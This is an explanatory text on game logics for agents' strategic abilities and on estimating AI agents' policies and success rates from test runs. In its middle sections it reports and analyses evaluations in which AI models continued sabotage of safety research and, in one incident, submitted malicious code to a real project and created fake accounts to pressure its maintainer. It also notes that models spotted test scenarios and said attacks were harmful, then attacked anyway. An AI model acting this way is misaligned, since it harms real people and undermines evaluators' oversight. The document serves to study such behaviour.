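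Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2015) compare exact and shortcut methods in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*. In one of their test games, workers attack or defend three castles, and the program must decide whether the workers of two castles can together bring down the third. With three workers, one exact model checker took 72 seconds and another had not finished after two hours. With four workers, neither finished within two hours. A shortcut that works backwards step by step took about 0.02 seconds, but it can give wrong answers because it solves a slightly different problem.

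*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) collects the theoretical results. The table lists the worst-case complexity of checking a formula.

| What the players see | What they remember | ATL | ATL\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Only the present state | Polynomial time | Polynomial space |
| Everything | The whole history | Polynomial time | Doubly exponential time |
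| Part of the state | Only the present state | Δ₂<sup>P</sup>-complete | Polynomial space |
| Part of the state | The whole history | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Δ₂<sup>P</sup> is the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in this class. Undecidable problems are much harder, because no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

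Alur and colleagues had announced the undecidability result based on a private communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They take any Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, and build a three-player game from it. Players 1 and 2 can keep the game out of an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts.

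The construction represents the machine's tape with different histories of the same length. Some histories stand for cells, and others carry information between neighbouring cells. Each of the two players observes only one fact about the present state, so many histories look alike to a player, who must make the same move after all of them. Dima and Ţiplea arrange the game so that this constraint passes information along the tape and any wrong move leads to the error state. The players can avoid errors only by simulating the machine step by step. A program that could always determine whether they have a suitable strategy could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

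This proof relies on two players who cooperate but see different things, so it does not cover a lone agent. Alur and colleagues prove that, in turn-based games, the problem for a single agent can be solved in exponential time. Their method converts the game into one played on what the agent observes. The agent has full information in this new game, but the game may be exponentially larger. The problem is therefore solvable for the agent facing two doors, but may not be for a team of agents with separate views of a network.

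Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is also decidable for teams whose players' observations form a hierarchy, with each player seeing at least as much as the next.

A fixed limit on memory also makes strategies easier to check. The agent with repeated attempts, for example, needs to remember only whether it has already tried left. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), checking strategies with a fixed bound on memory has the same low complexity as checking strategies with no memory. If memory can be any finite size, the problem is as hard as with perfect recall in the cases studied.

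Malvone argues that strategies without memory are too weak to describe agents well, and that strategies over whole histories are too strong. An intermediate option is to allow only "natural" strategies, which are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent applies the first rule whose condition holds. For example, "If the left door has a lock, try right; otherwise try left" is a natural strategy with two rules. Deciding whether the agent has a winning natural strategy of at most a given size takes no more than polynomial space, even when the agent has partial information and memory.

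### Enforcing a probability

Every strategy so far has been deterministic. Tossing a coin to choose a door in the simultaneous game would not change the result in basic ATL, because the agent could still choose the locked door, so the losing path stays in the outcome set. To count the coin toss as an improvement, one has to consider the probability of the losing path.

Chen and Lu introduced probabilistic ATL, which attaches a probability bound to the operator. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩<sup>≥*k*</sup> ψ as true if *A* has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the other players, ψ holds with probability at least *k*. Strategies may now assign probabilities to moves.

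In the simultaneous game, let *q* again be the probability that the agent tries left and *r* the probability that the keeper locks left. The agent wins with probability *q* if the keeper always locks right (*r* = 0) and with probability 1 − *q* if the keeper always locks left (*r* = 1). For any other *r*, the agent's probability of winning is a weighted average of these two. A given *q* therefore guarantees a winning probability equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is greatest when *q* = 1/2. So ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩<sup>≥1/2</sup> F win is true, and the same formula with any higher bound is false.

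If the keeper locks each door with probability 1/2, the agent wins with probability 1/2 whatever it does. Although neither party could enforce any outcome without randomizing, the agent can use it to guarantee a win probability of at least 1/2, and the keeper can use it to keep that probability from going higher. The result is the same if the keeper moves first and hides which door it locked. If the agent can see which door is locked, it can enforce a win with probability 1.

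Random choice can also replace memory. In the hidden lock example with unlimited attempts, an agent without memory can choose each guess by tossing a coin. It fails *n* times in a row with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so it eventually gets through with probability 1. Under basic ATL, this strategy still fails, because an endless series of wrong guesses is possible, even though it has probability zero.

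Using these definitions requires a model of the game that specifies its rules and probabilities. Kurpiewski and colleagues had such a model in their study of the Perun rocket. They built it from flight data, including speed, pitch and position, and allowed for random changes in the weather. They could then ask, for example, whether the control system can guarantee, with at least a given probability, that the rocket stays on a safe path. Evaluators of AI agents seldom have such a model and would have to estimate the guaranteed probability from samples of play, which is a separate statistical problem.

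### Strategy Logic

In ATL, the strategies are hidden inside the operator ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩. One can state that a winning strategy exists but cannot give it a name and use it again later in the formula. Strategy Logic has variables for strategies, and Malvone lists what it adds to ordinary temporal logic:

- ∃*x*, "there is a strategy *x*"
- ∀*x*, "for every strategy *x*"
- (*a*, *x*), "player *a* follows strategy *x*"

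Once every player has a strategy, the strategy profile is complete. The agent's ability to win becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* (agent, *x*)(keeper, *y*) F win.

In words, the agent has a strategy *x* that wins whatever strategy *y* the keeper follows. This is false in the simultaneous game. If the quantifiers change places, the result is

∀*y* ∃*x* (agent, *x*)(keeper, *y*) F win,

which is true, because for each door the keeper might lock there is another door to try. In the second formula the choice of *x* may depend on the keeper's entire plan, including moves the keeper has not yet made, although so-called behavioural versions of the logic restrict this dependence.

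Testers who adjust an agent's prompts and tools until it beats one particular test network are looking for an *x* that defeats one particular *y*. Finding such an *x* for every network they tried would be evidence for the second formula, but the first requires a single *x* that defeats every network.

The claims behind the word "can" take a compact form in this notation. A successful run implies ∃*x* ∃*y* (agent, *x*)(keeper, *y*) F win, since the two parties could follow strategies that reproduce what happened. The existence claim has ∃*x* ∀*y* in front. For the guarantee claim, let *x* stand for the policy the agent actually follows, assuming that this policy leaves nothing to chance. The claim is then

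∀*y* (agent, *x*)(keeper, *y*) F win,

with no "there is" in front of it. A rate claim fixes both *x* and *y* and asks for a probability, so it needs a probabilistic version of the logic.

Strategy Logic can also express a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. Malvone notes that even ATL\* cannot express this. The definition has to hold one player's strategy fixed while the other player's varies, which requires names for the strategies. The simultaneous two-door game has no equilibrium without random choice, because whoever loses would have won by switching doors. The visible-lock game has an equilibrium in which the agent tries the door without the lock, and the keeper cannot improve its own result by changing strategy.

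The expressiveness of Strategy Logic makes model checking harder. With full information and memory, the problem is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time it may take. Researchers therefore work with fragments. One of them, Strategy Logic with simple goals, can express more than ATL with the same model-checking complexity.

### Having a strategy and knowing it

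A formula such as ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win concerns the strategies that exist in a game. The player may not know which of them wins.

Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving vehicles at a crossing. Each vehicle knows whether it is inside the crossing but cannot see the other. At each step it chooses to be in or out, and the vehicles collide if both are inside and leave at the same moment. Vehicle 1 can prevent a collision on its own by staying out. Suppose instead that both vehicles want to collide and that both are in fact outside. A joint strategy without memory would work if each vehicle drove in when outside and out when inside, because they would then enter and leave together.

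However, neither vehicle knows that the other is outside. If one had started inside, the same strategy would make them swap places forever without colliding. No other joint strategy without memory or chance produces a collision, even when both start outside. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that the vehicles "do not know how" to ensure a collision. Their formula for the joint ability is false because they require subjective ability, but it would be true under the objective definition.

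Logicians can state the difference with a knowledge operator, which Tabatabaei and Jamroga write as K. The formula K<sub>*a*</sub> φ is true if φ holds in every state that agent *a* cannot tell apart from the actual one. In the hidden lock example, after the keeper has moved, the agent considers two states possible. It has a winning move in each, so it has objective ability in both. The agent therefore knows that it has a winning move, but it does not know which move wins.

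An agent with subjective ability may still lose. Subjective ability requires that a winning strategy exist that fits what the agent can see, but the agent need not have worked that strategy out. Suppose that in the visible-lock game one agent always tries the door without the lock and another always tries the left door. They have the same moves and the same information, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win is true of both, although the second agent loses every time the keeper locks the left door.

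## What a set of runs leaves unknown about a strategy

Agents with the same moves and the same information can follow different strategies and still get the same results in a test. Suppose testers of the visible-lock game lock the left door in each of a thousand runs, and the agent tries the right door and wins every time. These wins don't show whether the agent is avoiding the lock or always trying the right door without looking. If the keeper ever locks the right door, only an agent that avoids the lock will win.

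Let *a* be the probability that the agent wins after the history "left locked", and *b* the probability that it wins after "right locked". A thousand wins are strong evidence that *a* is close to 1. They give no information about *b*, because "right locked" never occurred. Against a keeper who locks left with probability *r*, the agent's success rate is

P(win) = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If *a* is 1 and the keeper locks left in 90% of runs, the success rate is between 90% and 100%. If the keeper always locks right, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The untested history therefore matters little to a rate claim about a setting that resembles the test, but it leaves a guarantee claim completely unresolved.

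Testers learn more from the same thousand runs when the agent can't tell whether the left or the right door is locked, because it then has to behave the same way in both cases. If it tries the right door in every run, they can infer that it would also try the right door when that door is locked, and would lose.

The agent's sequence of observations is therefore what matters. Malvone treats two histories as indistinguishable if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell their states apart at any step. What an agent can observe may also change during a run. In *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) attach observation to strategies instead of players, so their logic can describe a player who loses a sensor and sees less from then on.

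### Counting the decision points

Longer games have far more histories than testers can observe. An example is a run in which the agent and the keeper play ten rounds of the simultaneous game and both remember the earlier rounds. A decision point is a history after which the agent must choose.

If the agent's policy is deterministic, only the keeper's choices can make runs differ. The number of decision points doubles each round, from one in round 1 to 512 in round 10. Each run passes through one decision point per round, so 100 runs can reach at most 100 of them in any round.

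| Round | Decision points | Most that 100 runs can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 127 | 127 |
| 8 | 128 | 100 |
| 9 | 256 | 100 |
| 10 | 512 | 100 |
| Total | 1,023 | 427 |

Even 100 perfectly planned runs leave 596 decision points unvisited. The agent could try either door at each of them, so at least 2<sup>596</sup> deterministic policies fit the record equally well.

Unplanned runs cover fewer decision points than planned ones. If the keeper tosses a coin in every round, 100 runs take the agent through about 356 different decision points on average, but if the keeper always locks the left door, the agent reaches the same ten in every run. Testers can cover all 1,023 in 512 runs if the keeper's first nine choices follow a different sequence in each run. With coin tosses, they would need about 3,500 runs on average.

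If the agent also randomises, its own moves vary, and the number of decision points rises to 349,525. Visiting each point once is then not enough to identify the strategy, because a single move is only one draw from an unknown probability distribution.

These figures assume that the agent's behaviour at one decision point gives no clue to its behaviour at another. That is too pessimistic for most agents, because the same model produces every move, and a model that plays sensibly at 427 decision points will probably do so at many of the rest. But the runs don't establish this assumption about the agent, since someone could have trained the model to behave differently after one particular sequence of locks.

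### Differences that never show in play

Testers who visited every history would still not learn everything about how an agent randomises. A player with a mixed strategy randomly picks a complete deterministic plan before play begins and follows it, while a player with a behavioural strategy makes a fresh random choice at each decision point. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what it has seen or done, can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one without changing the probability of any sequence of events, whatever the other players do.

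Two agents play the visible-lock game, and each tosses a coin before the run to choose its strategy. Agent A chooses between "try the door without the lock" and "try the door with the lock". Agent B chooses between "always try left" and "always try right". Whichever door has the lock, each agent tries left with probability 1/2, so both win half their runs against any keeper.

Suppose the keeper locks left and the agent wins. Would it have won that same run if the keeper had locked right? Agent A would have, because it must have drawn the plan of avoiding the lock. Agent B must have drawn "always try right", so it would have lost. A third agent, which tosses its coin only after seeing the lock, has no plan for the other case. Independent runs cannot distinguish these three agents, however many we observe, because each run contains only one lock.

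Testers can tell Agents A and B apart if they can repeat a run with the same random draw but a different lock. This is sometimes possible in software, because a program started from the same seed (the number that initializes its random-number generator) produces the same draws again.

Kuhn's theorem does not hold for a player who forgets. For example, in the hidden-lock game with repeated attempts, an agent without memory could pick one door at random before the run and try it every time. It would get through at the first attempt with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. The agent can't reproduce this pattern by choosing at random again before each attempt, with the same 1/2 chance at the first, because it would eventually get through.

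### Beliefs that play never corrects

Players who learn only from experience can hold false beliefs indefinitely. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this in 1993 as a self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes about the others, and these beliefs are correct for every history that play reaches but may be wrong for any other. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because each strategy must be a best reply to the others' actual strategies.

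For example, in one case of the visible-lock game, the agent always tries the right door. The keeper wants the agent to fail but believes the agent avoids whichever door is locked. The keeper therefore expects to lose whichever door it locks, so it has no reason to stop locking the left one. The agent wins every run, so it has no reason to change either.

Every run confirms the keeper's belief, since the agent tries the door without the lock. But the keeper could win every run by locking that door instead. The profile is therefore self-confirming but isn't a Nash equilibrium. A spectator would see the same runs in the Nash equilibrium where the agent really does avoid the lock.

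Experimenting once with the right door would correct the mistake, but the keeper expects to gain nothing from it. A network operator may be in the same position when facing an attacker that has always got in. Testers have a better reason to experiment, because they want to know what the agent would do and don't mind losing a few rounds.

### Replies to moves that are never made

The same issue arises in Strategy Logic formulas. On the standard reading of ∀*y* ∃*x*, strategy *x* can depend even on what strategy *y* prescribes after histories that never occur, which no player could learn by watching the game.

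In *Reasoning About Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) studied a stricter reading, in which the move that *x* makes after a history may depend only on what the strategies introduced before *x* do after that history and the earlier histories that led to it. They called this reading elementary. In a later paper with the same main title, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) renamed it "behavioral" to match the game-theoretic term.

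The behavioural reading excludes only information about other histories, so *x* can still respond to the other player's present move. In the simultaneous two-door game, the formula ∀*y* ∃*x* (agent, *x*)(keeper, *y*) F win remains true, because *x* can depend on which door *y* is locking at that moment.

Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, give an example in which the two readings differ. A single player starts in a hall and goes to room A or room B. From either room the player goes on to one of two exits, 1 or 2. The formula requires that for every strategy *x* there is a strategy *y* that goes through room B and leaves by the same exit as *x*:

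∀*x* ∃*y* [(player, *y*) F B ∧ ((player, *y*) F exit 1 ↔ (player, *x*) F exit 1)].

This is true on the standard reading, because we can see which exit *x* reaches and choose a *y* that goes to room B and then to that exit.

On the behavioural reading it is false:

1. Take two strategies, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that both go from the hall to room A. From there *x*₁ goes to exit 1 and *x*₂ to exit 2. Let them agree on what they would do in room B.
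2. The reply *y* must go to room B. There it may consult only what *x* does in the hall and what *x* would do in room B.
3. On these points *x*₁ and *x*₂ are identical, so *y* must choose the same exit in reply to both.
4. That exit is wrong for one of them.

The negation of the formula is not true on the behavioural reading either. The behavioural reading is stricter, so anything true on it is also true on the standard reading, and the negation is false on the standard reading. A program that checks formulas on the behavioural reading therefore can't treat a formula's negation as true just because the formula is not true.

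The example compares two courses of events, one produced by *x* and the other by *y*. Logicians use the word "goal" for a statement about the single course of events that results when every player is assigned a strategy. Mogavero and colleagues describe One-Goal Strategy Logic, a fragment in which a formula concerns only one goal at a time. The two readings always agree in this fragment.

The agreement makes formulas much easier to check, because a program can choose moves one history at a time instead of searching through whole strategies. According to Mogavero and colleagues, checking then takes time at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, no worse than for ATL\*. In the full logic, every alternation between "for all" and "there is" can add another exponential. A program can also decide in doubly exponential time whether some game makes a given one-goal formula true, but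 for the full logic this question is undecidable.

The fragment can't be enlarged very far. An earlier paper claimed that the readings also agree for formulas that join several goals by "and", or several by "or", but Gardy and colleagues showed that they don't. They propose a looser behavioural reading, in which a reply may also depend on what every strategy did earlier in the present history, including strategies that the formula introduces later. Even the standard reading doesn't allow a reply to depend on those later strategies. With the looser reading, they found a larger fragment that programs can still check in doubly exponential time.

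"The agent has a strategy that wins against every keeper" is a one-goal claim, so whether it is true doesn't depend on whether strategies can respond to moves that are never made. "The agent does in the test what it would do in real use" compares two courses of events. To check such a claim, testers need a way to observe both.

### Starting an agent from a chosen history

Testers can often put a software agent into a situation it has not reached by itself. They save or write a record of earlier events, give it to the agent and let it continue. In the visible-lock game, they could start the agent after "right locked" and begin to estimate *b*. In the ten-round game, 1,023 restarts with one decision each would reveal an entire deterministic policy. Complete runs would reveal the same policy in 512 runs, with 5,120 decisions in total.

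AISI has tested whether models sabotage AI safety research. When runs started normally, it found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage on its own. AISI also started runs from a record that already contained reasoning and actions leading towards sabotage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls these continuation evaluations. In them, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

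These results are compatible because they measure different things. The probability that a run contains sabotage is the probability of reaching such a history multiplied by the probability of continuing from it. If the model almost never reaches such a history by itself, the fact that it often continues from one adds little to the risk in ordinary use. The risk is greater if something else can put the model in that position, such as another agent that hands over unfinished work or an attacker who plants text in the record.

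To stand in for the real situation, a restart must restore everything that affects the agent's next move, including its files, open connections and notes. The agent must also treat the record as its own past. A model that detects that it would never have written the record may behave differently from one that did write it.

### Replaying a run with changed facts

A recorded run gives testers a realistic history that they can change to see which facts affected the agent's behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a case where this was especially useful. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated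 character, so the investigators wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was a real person.

When the record of an agent's run grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made use of this step. They summarised the original run up to just before the malicious submission, added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model resume from there. A simulator without internet access made up the replies to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

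Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the investigators then added a section that told it not to attack, attacks fell to 3 of 25 samples. The original run could not have shown either result.

The investigators also stopped the run at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 replied more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task with the same summary, it attacked. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would do harm. Testers therefore can't find out what an agent would do in an unvisited history by asking it, because the question creates a new history in which the agent is answering a question instead of working on a task.

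Unchanged replays are also useful because they show how often an event recurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the most serious run from one point. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore the normal result from that point, but the 83% applies only to runs that reach it. The comparison also makes the other models look better or worse to an unknown extent, because they were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had produced and that they might never have reached.

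To find out how far the behaviour extends beyond one recorded history, Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a security exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. The investigators infer that Mythos 5 might attack more often where attacking is easier, but they didn't test such histories, and the inference assumes that the written reasoning accurately reflects why the model acted as it did.

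A replay is good evidence about the real situation only if the agent can't tell the two apart or treats them alike. An agent that recognises a simulation is at a different decision point because it has different information. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the generated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so the investigators left it out of the replay experiments. Other models recognised that the scenarios tested their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of samples, but newer Anthropic models considered it much more often and also attacked less. The investigators can't say how much of the improvement would remain if those models believed the situation was real.

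### Learning the agent as a machine

Computer scientists can reconstruct a complete policy from a limited number of tests if the policy is simple enough. They represent it as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state determines the agent's next move, and each new observation takes the machine to its next state.

In the ten-round game, suppose the agent tries the right-hand door first and then always tries the door that was unlocked in the previous round. It has 1,023 decision points but needs only two states, "try left" and "try right". If testers know that the agent has at most two states, they can discover its whole policy in four runs of three rounds each, one for each combination of the keeper's first two choices. This works because any two machines with at most two states each either always make the same moves or differ somewhere in the first three rounds.

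Without the bound, the same four runs leave 1,016 decision points unknown. A looser bound helps much less. Two machines with at most five states each may not make different moves until the ninth round, so this method has to cover 511 decision points. With at most six states, it has to cover all 1,023.

Dana Angluin published a more efficient method in 1987. Her algorithm uses queries to learn what the machine does after chosen sequences of observations, and it builds a model from the answers. Another query checks whether the model is correct. If it isn't, the algorithm needs a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine differ. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states requires at most *n* proposed models. The number of queries grows only polynomially with *n* and the length of the longest counterexample.

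Testers can answer the questions about particular sequences by running the agent. They have no direct way to find out whether a model is correct, since that is what they wanted to know in the first place. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed a way round this in 1999, which they called black-box checking:

1. Learn a model of the system from its responses.
2. Use a model checker to look for a course of events in which the model breaks the requirement.
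3. If there is one, try it on the real system. Either the system breaks the requirement as well, or the two behave differently and the learner has a counterexample.
4. If there is none, compare the model and the system on enough sequences to rule out every other machine up to an assumed number of states.

Step 4 can require a very large number of tests, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the gap between the assumed number of states and the number in the model. In the worst case, no choice of tests avoids this growth. For example, an agent whose policy has just eleven states could play sensibly except after one particular sequence of nine locks. Testers who don't know the sequence may have to try all 512.

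These methods also require that the agent always respond the same way to the same observations and that testers be able to reset it to its starting point. Testers can usually reset a language-model agent, but it normally chooses its words at random. It is also hard to justify a useful bound on the number of its states, because its next move can depend on any word in the preceding text. To set such a bound, testers would have to assume that the agent treats huge numbers of different texts alike.

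### Fitting a Markov model to recorded runs

A Markov model allows for randomness, and an evaluator can build one directly from recorded runs. The evaluator sorts the moments of each run into a few states, such as "searching", "has a password" and "finished", and counts how often each state follows another. These frequencies become the model's transition probabilities. A model checker can then calculate, for example, the probability that the agent finishes within 20 steps, even if few of the recorded runs lasted that long.

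The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, not on how the agent got there. This assumption can fail in the hidden-lock game with repeated attempts. The keeper chooses a door by tossing a coin, and the agent tries left and then, if necessary, right. In 100 typical runs, the agent gets through 50 times at the first attempt and 50 times at the second. If the evaluator uses a single state, "still outside", the record contains 100 successes in 150 attempts, or a success probability of 2/3 per attempt.

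| | Real probability | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Through at the first attempt | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Through within two attempts | 1 | 8/9 |

The model overstates the agent's chance of success on the first attempt and understates its chance over two attempts. More runs would not help, because the error comes from the choice of states. Splitting "still outside" into "before the first attempt" and "after one failure" corrects both figures. In a long run on a computer network, it is much harder to see which differences between moments matter, and each further split leaves fewer observations per state.

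A fitted model also has the same gaps as the runs. If the testers of the visible-lock game always locked the left door, they have no observations for the state "right locked". An evaluator who uses the model checker to calculate the worst case over all keepers must still enter some probability for that state. Entering 1/2 by default gives a worst-case value of 50% for both an agent that always avoids the lock and one that always tries the right door, when the correct values are 100% and 0% respectively.

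## Estimating a success rate from repeated runs

A success rate is much easier to estimate than a whole policy, because testers only have to count how often the agent succeeds. They don't need to know which decision points it reached or why it acted as it did.

### Eight successes in ten

The share of successful runs estimates *p*, the agent's probability of success on a task in a given setting, if the runs are independent and neither the agent nor the setting changes between them.

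If an agent completes a task in 8 of 10 runs, its estimated success rate is 0.8, but quite different values of the true rate *p* could have produced the same record. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes only the values that would make the record very surprising. Eight or more successes would occur in only 2.5% of ten-run series if *p* were 0.444, and eight or fewer would occur in only 2.5% if *p* were 0.975, so the interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.975.

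The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If testers calculate such an interval after every series of runs, the interval will contain the true success rate at least 95% of the time.

In the two-door game, the agent with a 62% success rate against its keeper wins at least eight games in about a fifth of ten-game series. A spectator who saw one of those series could easily conclude that the agent's success rate was 80%. AISI's ten-run tests are just as imprecise. Three successes in ten give an interval from 7% to 65%, and the later version's six in ten give 26% to 88%. The interval narrows slowly with more runs, and even 80 successes in 100 give 71% to 87%.

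### At least once, or every time

If *k* runs are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the probability that all of them succeed is pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both from the record. Milletarì and Kundu give the standard estimators for *c* successes in *n* runs, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*:

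- pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first formula gives the proportion of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the proportion that contain only successes. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that if testers repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true value.

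A simpler method, called a plug-in estimate, is to put the observed success rate straight into the definition. The table below compares the results of the two methods for 8 successes in 10 runs. The last column shows the results of putting both ends of the 95% interval for *p* into the definition.

| Quantity | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
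| pass^3 | 56/120 = 0.467 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| pass^8 | 1/45 = 0.022 | 0.8⁸ = 0.168 | 0.002 to 0.82 |

The two estimates of pass^8 differ by a factor of more than seven because only the plug-in method can count the same success more than once. The unbiased method looks at groups of eight different runs, and only one of the 45 possible groups avoids both failures. The plug-in method in effect draws eight times from the record, putting each run back after drawing it. Milletarì and Kundu show that this makes the plug-in estimate too high on average, unless *k* is 1 or the agent always succeeds or always fails.

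The unbiased estimate is correct on average but imprecise. If *p* is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 0.168, but ten runs can produce only four estimates, which are 0 (with probability 32%), 0.022 (30%), 0.2 (27%) and 1 (11%). The unbiased estimates average 0.168, whereas the plug-in estimates average 0.287. Both methods have a standard error, the typical distance of an estimate from its own average, of about 0.3. For this agent, testers would need about 250 runs to estimate *p* to within five percentage points, and about 700 to estimate pass^8 as closely.

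The usual formula for the standard error gives zero when every run succeeds, but ten successes in a row don't show that an agent never fails.

### From one task to many

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, and an agent's success probability varies across them. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of a population of tasks and with probability 0.8 on the rest. On a task picked at random, it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is its mean success rate over the population.

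Testers who estimate this mean from a sample can go wrong in two ways. They may draw too many easy tasks, or the agent may be lucky on the tasks they draw. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

(τ² + *s*²/*N*) / *M*.

Here τ² is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and *s*² is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run's result around its own task's probability. In the example, τ² is 0.0675 and *s*² is 0.16. More runs per task reduce only the second term. The table gives the standard error with 100 tasks, in percentage points. The middle column omits τ² and applies if the testers want to know only about those 100 tasks.

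| Runs per task | Mean of these 100 tasks | Mean of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.6 |

Ten runs of 100 tasks and one run of 1,000 tasks both take 1,000 attempts, but the second plan would reduce the population error from 2.9 points to 1.5. Testers who want the population mean should therefore prefer new tasks to repeated runs, if they can get them. They need repeated runs to estimate pass^k, because a single run can't show whether a success would happen again.

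*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two means "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The formula for the population also assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Designers usually choose benchmark tasks deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice.

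As a shortcut, testers often treat all the runs as independent draws with one success probability, ignoring which task each run came from. This can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the result, depending on which mean they want to estimate.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) contains an example of the first error. A small coding agent succeeded in about 19.5% of 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks. The shortcut gives a standard error of 1.75 points. But over eight runs per task, the agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied on only the other 35. The variation within tasks gives a standard error of 1.01 points. If the 128 tasks were instead a random sample from a larger population, the standard error for the population mean would be about 3 points, and the shortcut would understate it.

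Milletarì and Kundu produced the second error in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The shortcut gave a standard error of 2.5 points for the population mean, while the correct calculation gave 7.3.

Even correctly calculated intervals are often wide. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 75 healthcare administration tasks. It calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing 75 tasks from the original set, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varied. The best agent succeeded in 28% of its runs, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 37%. It succeeded in all three runs on 18.7% of tasks (its pass^3 score), with an interval from about 11% to 28%.

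### Why a mean rate can't be cubed

The population's pass^3 is the average of the tasks' own pass^3 values, 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.134. Cubing the mean success rate gives 0.35³ = 0.043, less than a third of the correct figure. This calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, but three successes in a row come almost entirely from the easy quarter. Using the mean success rate also makes pass@3 too high, at 0.725 instead of 0.614, because a retry on a hard task usually fails too.

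Real agents can differ from the evenly spread case by much more than this. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that require operating a computer. The model solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Its mean success rate was 87%. If it had that chance on every task, it would solve only about half of the tasks in all five runs, but it solved 84% of them that consistently.

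Agents are less consistent on other kinds of work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 customer-service and office-support tasks and ran each model 20 times on every task. A run counted as a success only if it left the databases in the right state with no unwanted changes.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
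| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

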